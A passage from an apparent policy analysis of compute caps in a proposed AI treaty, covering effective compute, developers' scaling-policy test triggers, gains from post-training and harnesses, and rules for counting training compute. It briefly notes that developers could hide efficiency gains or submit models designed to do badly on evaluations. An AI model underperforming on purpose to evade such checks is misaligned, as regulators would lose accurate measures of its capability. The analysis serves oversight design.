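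The second way is to use an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the 2025 capability scale of Ho and colleagues, and to convert gains at constant compute into compute savings using k, the benefit of extra compute. This is quick and needs no new training runs, but any error in k becomes an error in the cap. If models at constant compute improve by 0.3 units in a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP falls to 2.2 × 10²³ using the LLaMA 2 family's k of 0.20, but to 8 × 10²² using LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. The index also has to stay the same from year to year, and Artificial Analysis has already shown how easily a private company can change one.

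Searching for a matching run seems the better method for a treaty, and a public body would have to do it. MIRI's draft would give inspectors the code and data for every run above 10²² FLOP, which is most of what they would need. So far, though, only AI developers have put effective compute into binding rules of their own, and they did the measuring themselves.

### What the companies did with it

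Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of safety rules that took effect in September 2023, defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as prediction error on a test set. It would test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

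The policy also included a margin. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at about 6× less effective compute than the capability level it was worried about. This margin had to be larger than the growth in effective compute allowed between tests. If the dangerous level is reached at an effective compute of D, a model just under the warning level has about D/6. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown fourfold, to two thirds of D. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for any training that continues during testing.

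OpenAI chose a shorter interval. It promised, when announcing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), to run evaluations at every twofold increase in effective compute during training runs (quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*).

Anthropic's numbers changed as follows:

| Date of Anthropic's policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Buffer below the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
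| September 2023 | 4× effective compute | 3 months | 6× |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 4× effective compute | 6 months of post-training gains | no fixed number |
| July 2026 | none | a risk report every 3–6 months | no fixed number |

In explaining its first revision, Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It said it dropped the 6× buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed. Staff would instead informally estimate how further training and research might change the results. A company that revises its own rules has an obvious interest in looser ones. But even with full access to its models and methods, Anthropic could not defend a particular number, and a treaty body would usually know less.

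The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 contained something close to a cap in effective compute. If a model turned out to need stronger protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would train no model of comparable or greater capability, defined as 1× or more in effective compute, until the protection was ready. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause the run. Anthropic described the measurement, a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science, as "an open research question".

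Anthropic's metric also left out a large part of progress. The company counted post-training gains in calendar months because it had no way to convert them into effective compute. For another purpose, it estimated that effective compute had grown about 35× a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2× from larger runs, 2.8× from better algorithms and an informal guess of 3× from post-training. At that rate, the old 6× buffer would last six months. A cap would stop the growth from larger runs, leaving 8.4× a year, and the buffer would last ten months. That may be enough for a company that can stop a training run the same day, but it is very little time for a treaty.

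By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer included the compute multiples. It commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Effective compute now appears mainly in a footnote on what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If a normal year brings 3× the compute and 3× the efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is 9×, and a year at double speed would bring 81×.

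OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests one reason developers might lose interest in compute triggers. Advances in reasoning had made new capabilities possible with less training than before, and OpenAI was releasing better models more often. It wanted evaluations that could keep up with the releases, with occasional deeper checks. A trigger based on effective compute could in principle capture gains from reasoning, but only if the metric includes them, and Anthropic's metric did not.

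These precedents show that developers found the unit usable for deciding when to run tests. An error there makes a test a few weeks early or late, but under a cap the same error would determine whether a training run is a crime.

### Choosing the reference

Gundlach and colleagues raise the most basic difficulty, which is that measured progress depends on the reference algorithm. When the gain from a new method grows with the size of the run, progress can look exponential relative to one reference algorithm and zero relative to another. The gain can vary even for one pair of algorithms. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 29× at one level of prediction error and about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. A regulator who had written a cap in LSTM-equivalent FLOP could therefore have justified lowering the raw limit by either factor.

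It helps to measure the conversion from raw to effective compute at the cap itself. If the regulator looks for the run that matches a reference model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP, the result applies at the capability level the law targets, and the regulator doesn't have to extrapolate from small experiments. A treaty with several thresholds would then need a separate conversion for each, so MIRI's limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP might have to fall at different speeds.

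Scale dependence still weakens protection against cheating. Suppose the cap is two OOMs below the danger point and a new method's gain grows by a factor of 1.9 with each OOM, as in the LSTM comparison. The gain at the danger point is then 3.6 times the gain at the cap. Legal runs are no more dangerous than before, because the limit has come down to match. But someone who breaks the law can now reach the danger point by exceeding the limit 28-fold, down from 100-fold.

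The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of model. A recipe that matches the reference on general knowledge may be far better at finding software vulnerabilities, and a limit based on the average would allow it. Anthropic's plan to weight its tests towards dangerous fields was a sensible answer. A regulator could go further and base the limit on the dangerous field that has improved most, though this would lower the cap for everyone.

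### Distilled models

A model's effective compute is the amount of compute the reference recipe would have needed to match it. For a distilled model, this amount is unclear because its training depended on a stronger model that the reference recipe did not use. If a saving like DistilBERT's counts as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, the limit falls by 1.5 OOMs for every developer, including those with no strong model to learn from. If it doesn't count, a developer with a strong model can stay within the limit and produce a model well above the intended level.

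A treaty could count the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total. A model distilled from Grok 4 would then count as at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed a cap of 10²⁴, however little compute its own training used. This would close the gap in principle, but inspectors would have to know where the training data came from, which is hard now that text written by AI models is common on the web. It may be safer to include distilled models when measuring E for as long as models trained above the cap remain available, and accept a lower cap for everyone.

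### Secret methods and who supplies the numbers

Measuring the best recipe requires knowing it, but developers treat their methods as trade secrets, and some of the secrecy is a safety measure. Anthropic's first policy called for restricting training techniques to staff who needed them, so that dangerous models would not spread. Its current policy allows it to leave technical details of its models and training methods out of its public risk reports. That policy also provides for outside reviewers who see nearly everything but may not reveal secrets such as a model's architecture or size. Treaty inspectors could work under similar terms, but they would be carrying the industry's most valuable secrets between rival countries.

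A cap on effective compute also gives developers a reason to hide efficiency improvements. A developer that admits to a tenfold improvement loses nine tenths of its permitted raw compute, but if it conceals the improvement, it keeps the compute and still benefits from the improvement. Developers could hold back their best training methods when the regulator takes its measurements, or submit models designed to do badly on the tests. Under a cap on raw compute, they gain nothing by looking inefficient, at least until someone revises the cap.

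One official value of E for all developers would reduce this temptation, because a company's report would have less influence on its own limit. The value would have to follow the best methods in use, since efficiency varies widely even among models from the same developer.

### Which number belongs in the law

The strongest argument for raw FLOP is that an inspector can calculate it before training starts, whereas the effective compute of a run with a new recipe is uncertain until someone has trained and tested the model. A court would also have trouble convicting a developer using a disputed scaling curve.

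The law can state a limit in raw FLOP while a technical body uses effective compute to decide what the limit should be next. Governments do much the same when they set minimum wages in money and revise them with a price index. Suppose that in 2028 the technical body concludes that efficiency has improved by somewhere between 6× and 30× since 2026. It can adopt the cautious end, 30×, and lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²². Experts may still dispute the estimate without casting doubt on whether a given run is legal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects a similar division. It was written for laws such as the EU's AI Act and depends on specific legal compute thresholds, while the company's own safety framework does not.

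The margin still shrinks between revisions. With a revision every two years and progress of 3× a year, it has to cover 0.95 OOM of progress. If the estimate of E could be too low by a factor of 3, that adds 0.48 OOM, for a total of about 1.4. At 10× a year, the total is 2.5. The margin must also cover any methods that developers have hidden. A cap on raw compute that nobody revises would need a margin of 4.8 to 10 OOMs to last ten years at these rates, so even a rough measurement of effective compute would allow a much smaller margin, provided that governments act on it.

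## Gains from post-training and from use at run time

A compute cap limits new training runs, but developers can still improve existing models. They can fine-tune a model on better examples, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or let it compute for longer before it answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These methods usually take far less compute than the original training run, and some require no training. A model that was safe when a cap took effect could therefore become dangerous later without anyone breaking the cap.

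A single post-training or run-time technique often improves performance on suitable tasks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Subtracting an OOM from the margin for every technique would be a mistake, though, because some estimates of the danger point and some measured rates of progress already include these gains.

### Converting techniques into training compute

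Davidson and colleagues seem to have made the first systematic comparison of these techniques, using the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. They searched published papers for cases where a small model with a technique outperformed a larger model without it, and ran no experiments themselves. The ratio between the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those questions was at least 20×.

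Where no such pair existed, they estimated the gain from the slope of scores against compute. In one mathematics experiment, using 200 times the compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of checking solutions raised it by 8. The better checking was therefore equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

The table shows some of their results. The OOMs follow from the gains.

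| Technique | Gain on suitable tasks | OOMs | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× | 1.3 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Using a web browser | over 13× | 1.1 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9× | 1.0 | none | 10× |
| Generating 100 solutions and letting a second model choose | over 26× | 1.4 | 0.05% | 200× |
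| Running the model as an agent that tests and revises its code | over 10× | 1.0 | none | 80× |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10× | 1.0 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the paper's estimated gains are between 5× and 30×, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, and many are lower bounds. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run, which makes it affordable to far more people than training a large model.

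Toolformer gained nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Very large estimated gains can be misleading, because they may only mean that more training compute would hardly have helped. On a mathematics test, one combination of fine-tuning and voting among many answers was estimated to be worth a 1,200,000-fold increase in training compute, which Davidson and colleagues think shows that their formula had broken down. They also suspect that researchers choose tests on which their own techniques do well.

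As with changes to a model's design, the gains don't simply multiply. Six changes to AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, gave a combined gain of only about 6×. Some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, are also hard to improve on once everyone uses them. Others leave more room for progress. For example, the 8× gain from better checking came on top of an earlier gain from checking solutions at all.

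AlphaCode also shows that run-time compute can replace training compute. A small version that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a version that had 100 times the training compute but generated only a thousand. The small version has about a thirtieth as many parameters, so each attempt takes less compute, and its total run-time compute was only about 33 times higher (1,000 ÷ 30). Someone who needs just a few answers could easily supply that much.

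### What reasoning was worth

Reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that, on a test of graduate-level science, the gain for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was equivalent to about a 9× increase in training compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning would need to match o1. They then divided this by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

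Other tests and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The researchers think the reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. That would add less than 0.1 OOM to the compute count, while the gain is about one OOM.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which helps separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. Each contributed about 3×, or half an order of magnitude, to a tenfold gain. A regulator who tested such a model with extended thinking turned off would miss the share that came from longer answers.

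These estimates depend on guesses about which model was the basis for which. They also ignore other improvements made in the meantime, which could make the true gain from reasoning larger. Only about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, but the gain was greatest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The gain for dangerous abilities may vary in the same way. A program can check in seconds whether a cyberattack works, while checking a biological experiment takes laboratory work, so reasoning training may lower the danger point faster for cyberattacks than for biology.

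### How far reinforcement learning can take a model

If developers keep adding reinforcement learning to the same model, the gains eventually level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes this with a curve that can be written as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/X)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after X operations of reinforcement learning. R₀ is the share it solved beforehand, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets the steepness. Suppose, with made-up values, that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It reaches 40% at M operations, 56% at ten times M and 59.6% at a hundred times M. The last tenfold increase in compute adds only about three points. The total gain is limited for one model with one set of training problems, though better methods could raise the ceiling.

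Most runs stop well before the ceiling, so it is hard to know in advance where it is. Well below the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts based on this pattern were highly reliable in mathematics for runs up to twice as long as those already observed, but less so in coding and planning. A factor of two is only 0.3 OOM, so a regulator can't say much about a run ten times as large.

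The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower prediction error after pre-training did better with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models trained on more games improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this holds for much larger models, a given amount of reinforcement learning will do more for an existing model trained above the cap than for a new model trained below it.

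Their results also bear on whether testers can predict a gain. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. Testers could detect such an ability in advance by letting the model try many times. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, which testers could easily miss. It also strengthened some wrong moves.

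Post-training seems to have helped much more with mathematics than with knowledge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the best score developers could reach at each level of pre-training compute. This score was fairly stable from one period to the next on four of six tests, but it kept rising in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated top score on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, which tests mostly knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Not all of these gains came from post-training, because developers also trained newer small models on more and better data.

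### One model with two scores

The software around a model can also change how capable it appears. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results from September 2026 for the same trained model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by how few moves a player needs compared with humans. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and controls what it can remember. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's way of managing long conversations.

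The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The choice of harness mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

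OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games without retraining. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

We can't convert Astra's 37-point improvement into OOMs because we would need a curve of standard-harness scores against training compute, and ARC Prize does not publish training compute with its results. Even with such a curve, a score of 99.9% is so close to the maximum that a tiny error in the score could change the answer by orders of magnitude.

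The standard harness is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and its products normally let them do so. Compared with ordinary use, the second harness may add nothing, while the standard one lowers performance. Mixing results from the two can also make progress in training look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Changing the harness for Astra accounted for 37 points of the 92-point difference.

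A test can badly understate what a model can do. If a regulator estimates the danger point with a harness that holds models back, the models will look safer than they are and the regulator will overestimate the danger point.

### Adding these gains to the margin

The formula for the time buffer can allow for such an error with a one-off step, s. This is the number of OOMs that people could gain from techniques that already exist but that the testers left out when they estimated the danger point. The buffer is then

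t = (m − s) / log₁₀(r)

The table shows the effect on a margin of two OOMs.

| Gain that the tests missed | Step | Buffer at 3× a year | Buffer at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 5× | 0.7 OOM | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 OOM | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 30× | 1.5 OOMs | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

An allowance of one order of magnitude would cover a missed gain as large as the one from reasoning, and an allowance of 1.5 would cover most of the single techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied. They recommend testing models with the best enhancements available, which would make the step smaller, and adding a safety buffer for enhancements that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's old rule of re-testing after six months of post-training gains served a similar purpose.

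A cap can't undo the training of models that already exist, so their distance from the danger point needs a separate calculation. Suppose the danger point is 10²⁸ FLOP, a made-up value. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times less. If a new technique improved its performance on the dangerous task as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, Grok 4 would reach the danger point, however low the cap was. That gain would have to come on top of any techniques its developer has already applied. If the gap looks too small, governments would have to restrict access to the model or its use.

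New techniques also keep appearing, and their gains belong in r, the yearly rate. Combining Anthropic's informal guess of 3× a year for post-training with Ho and colleagues' historical rate would shorten the time a tenfold margin lasts from 2.3 years to 1.1. The post-training figure is very uncertain, and according to the Epoch AI post on algorithmic progress, there is too little public data to establish a trend.

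Many measured rates already include some of these gains, so adding them again would count them twice. MIRI's catch-up rate is one example, since Scher treated reasoning training as algorithmic progress, much like a new architecture, in the online discussion of MIRI's analysis. Multiplying his median of 16× by another 3× would give 48× a year and wrongly shorten the time a tenfold margin lasts from ten months to seven. The Epoch AI post's best guess of 10× a year also accounts for post-training. The 2025 studies by Ho and colleagues and by Whitfill and colleagues include part of it, so the right adjustment for them is somewhere between nothing and the full 3×.

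The gain from reasoning models can also be counted twice. A rate measured across 2024 and 2025 already includes their arrival. Adding an order of magnitude for reasoning is right only if the tests used to set the danger point left reasoning out.

### MIRI's separate limit on post-training

MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models would restrain large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If its pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3's did, its reinforcement learning took about 1.1 × 10²³, slightly over the limit. The limit would restrict larger models much more. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning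 was about 20% to 28%, and it rose with the size of the budget. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, 20% would be 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. Small chess models are weak evidence about the exact share, but the limit would clearly stop developers from spending anything close to that amount.

Fine-tuning that uses less compute would be largely unaffected. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, processed about 500 million tokens during reinforcement learning. By the standard approximation, training on that many tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. That is about 1/300 of the post-training limit and 1/30 of the level at which monitoring begins.

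The limit also does not restrict prompts, tools, better harnesses or longer reasoning, because none of these requires training. The agreement's restrictions on research might stop some people from developing such techniques, but inspectors who count training FLOP would not notice someone using them. MIRI acknowledges many uncertainties about how compute used in post-training or at run time affects performance.

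Like the main cap, the limit allows larger capability gains as methods improve. Its effect also depends on whether inspectors count successive rounds of post-training together. A much lower limit could catch more of the techniques that use little compute, but it would soon affect ordinary users. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would perform the 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of the InstructGPT example in less than six hours.

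## Errors in counting training compute

The calculations so far have assumed that a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10²⁴ FLOP. But developers estimate the number, and they may leave out some of the work that made the model capable. Honest estimates of the same run usually agree within a factor of two, a difference that amounts to a few months of buffer, while leaving work out can shorten the buffer by years.

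### Two ways to count

The first method estimates training compute from the model, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token. Running the model takes about two of the six, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which developers have duties under the EU's AI Act. In an annex on counting, the European Commission takes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens as an example:

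6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Repeated data counts every time. Another model on the Commission's list read 61 billion tokens 164 times, which comes to 10 trillion tokens.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should include only the parameters used for each token. Entering all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters would make the count ten times too high. The formula also ignores some extra work on long texts, but the effect is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

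The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. According to Scher and colleagues, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it is about twice as fast. At the 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, the formula gives MIRI's figure of 730 days (6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) for 16 of these chips to reach its cap:

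16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × (6.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the chips would perform only 5 × 10²³ operations in that time and would need four years to reach the cap. A negotiator who assumed 16-bit training would therefore think a small secret cluster needs twice as long to reach the cap as it really does.

Utilisation is a larger source of uncertainty. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, so an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the running time could misjudge the training compute by a factor of three.

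When developers disclose enough detail to use both methods, the results are fairly close. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4×. They recommend that developers report both counts and that regulators use the geometric mean, which in the average case is within a factor of 1.18 of each. (Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference when the counts are close.)

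If a cap is applied to the average of two compute counts, understating one of them lowers the official figure. For example, if the count based on hardware is 10²⁴ and the developer's count based on parameters is 10²³, the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10²³. It would be safer to use the higher count until someone explains the gap.

The comparison also works only if the two counts are independent. Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens a model processes per second. A hardware count that uses this utilisation figure largely repeats the count based on parameters, so inspectors would need measurements from the chips themselves.

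The methods could give very different results for one of the Commission's examples, a model with one billion parameters. The Commission estimates that training it took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The parameter formula would give that result only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Perhaps utilisation was much lower than 50%, or the chips also did work that the formula doesn't count.

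### How much time an error costs

If the true compute is e times the official count, the margin is smaller by log₁₀(e) OOMs. The time buffer is then shorter by

log₁₀(e) / log₁₀(r) years

The table applies this to errors of different sizes.

| True compute, compared with the count | How it could happen | OOMs lost | Years lost at 3× a year | Years lost at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | an error at the Commission's limit | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
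| 1.4× | the average gap between the two methods | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 2× | assuming 16-bit numbers for an 8-bit run | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 3× | assuming 20% utilisation when it was 60% | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 10× | missing nine tenths of the work | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the true figure is within 30% of their reported estimate. Even a 30% error would lose less than three months at 3× a year. A treaty could avoid this loss by making the developer bear the uncertainty. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a developer could get approval for a run only if its estimate was at most about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so that a 30% error would still leave the run within the cap.

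### What belongs in the count

Deciding which computation to include is harder. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but lists several exceptions. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all compute the developer uses on a project, except for work done only to reduce risks to society. It would also exclude compute used to produce resources that are already openly available.

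| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data | count it, including rejected samples | leave it out if other models could use the data | count it |
| Generating public training data | leave it out | leave it out | leave it out, unless the developer released the data recently |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | leave it out | leave it out if the teacher is fixed | count it, unless the teacher is openly available |
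| Training runs that the developer discards | leave them out | leave them out | count them |

**Synthetic data** can take far more compute to generate than to train on. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates text for a student model with 10 billion, and the developer keeps one sample in ten. Each token kept takes 2 × 10¹² operations to generate but 6 × 10¹⁰ to train on. If the student is trained on each token once, a count that leaves out generation is too low by a factor of 34, or 1.5 OOMs. An error of that size is equivalent to 3.2 years of buffer at 3× a year.

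The Commission's rule would cover this if the data stayed private, but it exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer could therefore generate a dataset, publish it and train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months.

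Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data even when it is private, because datasets are hard to audit for synthetic text and because they don't want to treat developers who make their own data differently from those who buy it. These concerns are reasonable for a law that decides which models get extra scrutiny, but the exemption seems too generous for a cap.

**Teacher models** raise a similar problem. The Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train a teacher, which Casper and colleagues supported, but the final version leaves it out. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, but whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes R1's training. That omission may be modest in FLOP, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. MIRI puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V3 at roughly 3 × 10²⁴, so if inspectors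 counted the shared base once, R1 would add about a third to V3's total, or 0.12 OOM. The omission is much larger when a small student learns from a very large teacher.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes correcting for the compute that distillation saves. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Savings were larger in other cases, and the paper recommends allowing for a factor of up to about ten. A student model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP could then count as 2 × 10²⁴ and exceed MIRI's cap. Inspectors wouldn't need to know how much compute the teacher model used, only that there was one. The correction also turns the count into a rough estimate of effective compute. If r already includes gains from distillation, the correction would count them a second time.

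**Reinforcement-learning rollouts** are the attempts a model generates during training. Erben and colleagues would count them because they depend on the model's current state. The Commission does not list them by name, but its general rule seems to include them. Leaving them out can make the count far too low. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. A count without the self-play would be too low by a factor of about 540, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. At 3× a year, that error equals 5.7 years of buffer.

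Language models usually need less search. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model trains once on every token it generates, a count that leaves out generation is a quarter too low. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, the true figure is 4.3 times the count, so a developer could use 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP while appearing to stay within MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

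Some post-training is too small to matter for the count. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on human preferences took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 1/80,000 of its original training. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total. If developers left those items out altogether, the count would be too low by at most 0.1 OOM, or about two and a half months at 3× a year. A regulator could still ask for details of a small item that affects dangerous abilities.

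**Merged models and models that are trained further** need a rule for counting the compute used in earlier training. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, specialises two copies with 3 × 10²³ FLOP each and merges the results, Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That exceeds MIRI's cap, although each copy was below it at 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission also includes the compute behind weights that a developer combines or reuses.

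Erben and colleagues make an exception when developers join existing models into a mixture of experts. They suggest counting only the largest component, because joining models may not create new abilities. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. They admit that developers could use this to hide compute, though they have seen no evidence that it is likely to become common. Under a cap, the exception would avoid overcounting but risk undercounting by a factor of ten in this example.

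Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos say this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. At 76%, training from scratch would take 4.2 times as much compute, or 0.62 OOM more. Adding up the compute used in each stage would not account for this saving, because it comes from a more efficient way of training.

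Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once its total compute exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They estimate that 14.4% more compute is enough for a statistically detectable improvement of 2% in prediction error. The Commission uses a third of the original compute as a sign that whoever modified a model has taken on a provider's duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Fine-tuning at these cut-offs increases total compute by only 0.06 and 0.12 OOM. But three successive modifications, each adding a third of the original compute, would double the total, and inspectors would miss this unless they added the modifications together.

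The groups disagree most clearly about **discarded runs**. Erben and colleagues see failed experiments as contributing to general knowledge, much like published research. Casper and colleagues worry that developers could hide substantial parts of a project by calling them discarded. Neither group estimates the size of the effect. For a cap on each model, it seems reasonable to leave out a run if its developers keep only the lessons from it, because the rate of algorithmic progress already reflects those lessons. If they reuse the run's parameters or data, the run has contributed directly to the new model and should be counted.

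**Number formats** should not affect the count, according to the Commission, which weights every operation equally whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues explain that, for the same number of operations, models trained at higher precision perform only slightly better. A cap that gave 8-bit operations half the weight of 16-bit ones would let developers who switched to 8-bit do twice as many and gain almost the full benefit of the extra operations.

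MIRI's draft needs different rules for chips and for training runs. Its measure of chip capacity multiplies speed by the number of bits used in each operation, so an H100 has the same rating at 8 bits as at 16, even though it can perform twice as many operations per day at 8 bits.

Very low precision creates a larger problem. For a kind of network that stores most parameters as single bits, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. This lower factor, which they derive from energy use, would reduce the count by a factor of 38, or 1.6 OOMs, for the same number of parameters and tokens. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to count operations equally. A cap that counts only floating-point operations might also miss such networks, because much of their arithmetic does not use floating-point numbers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, avoided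 that problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

### Errors in records of past models

Counting errors also affect estimates of r, where they can do more damage. Wrong entries in Epoch AI's database, including those for Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, pushed Scher's early estimate of catch-up progress to about 200× a year. A ten-year buffer would need 23 OOMs at that rate and 17.6 at his corrected mean of 57×, so a few wrong entries would have added more than five OOMs to the margin.

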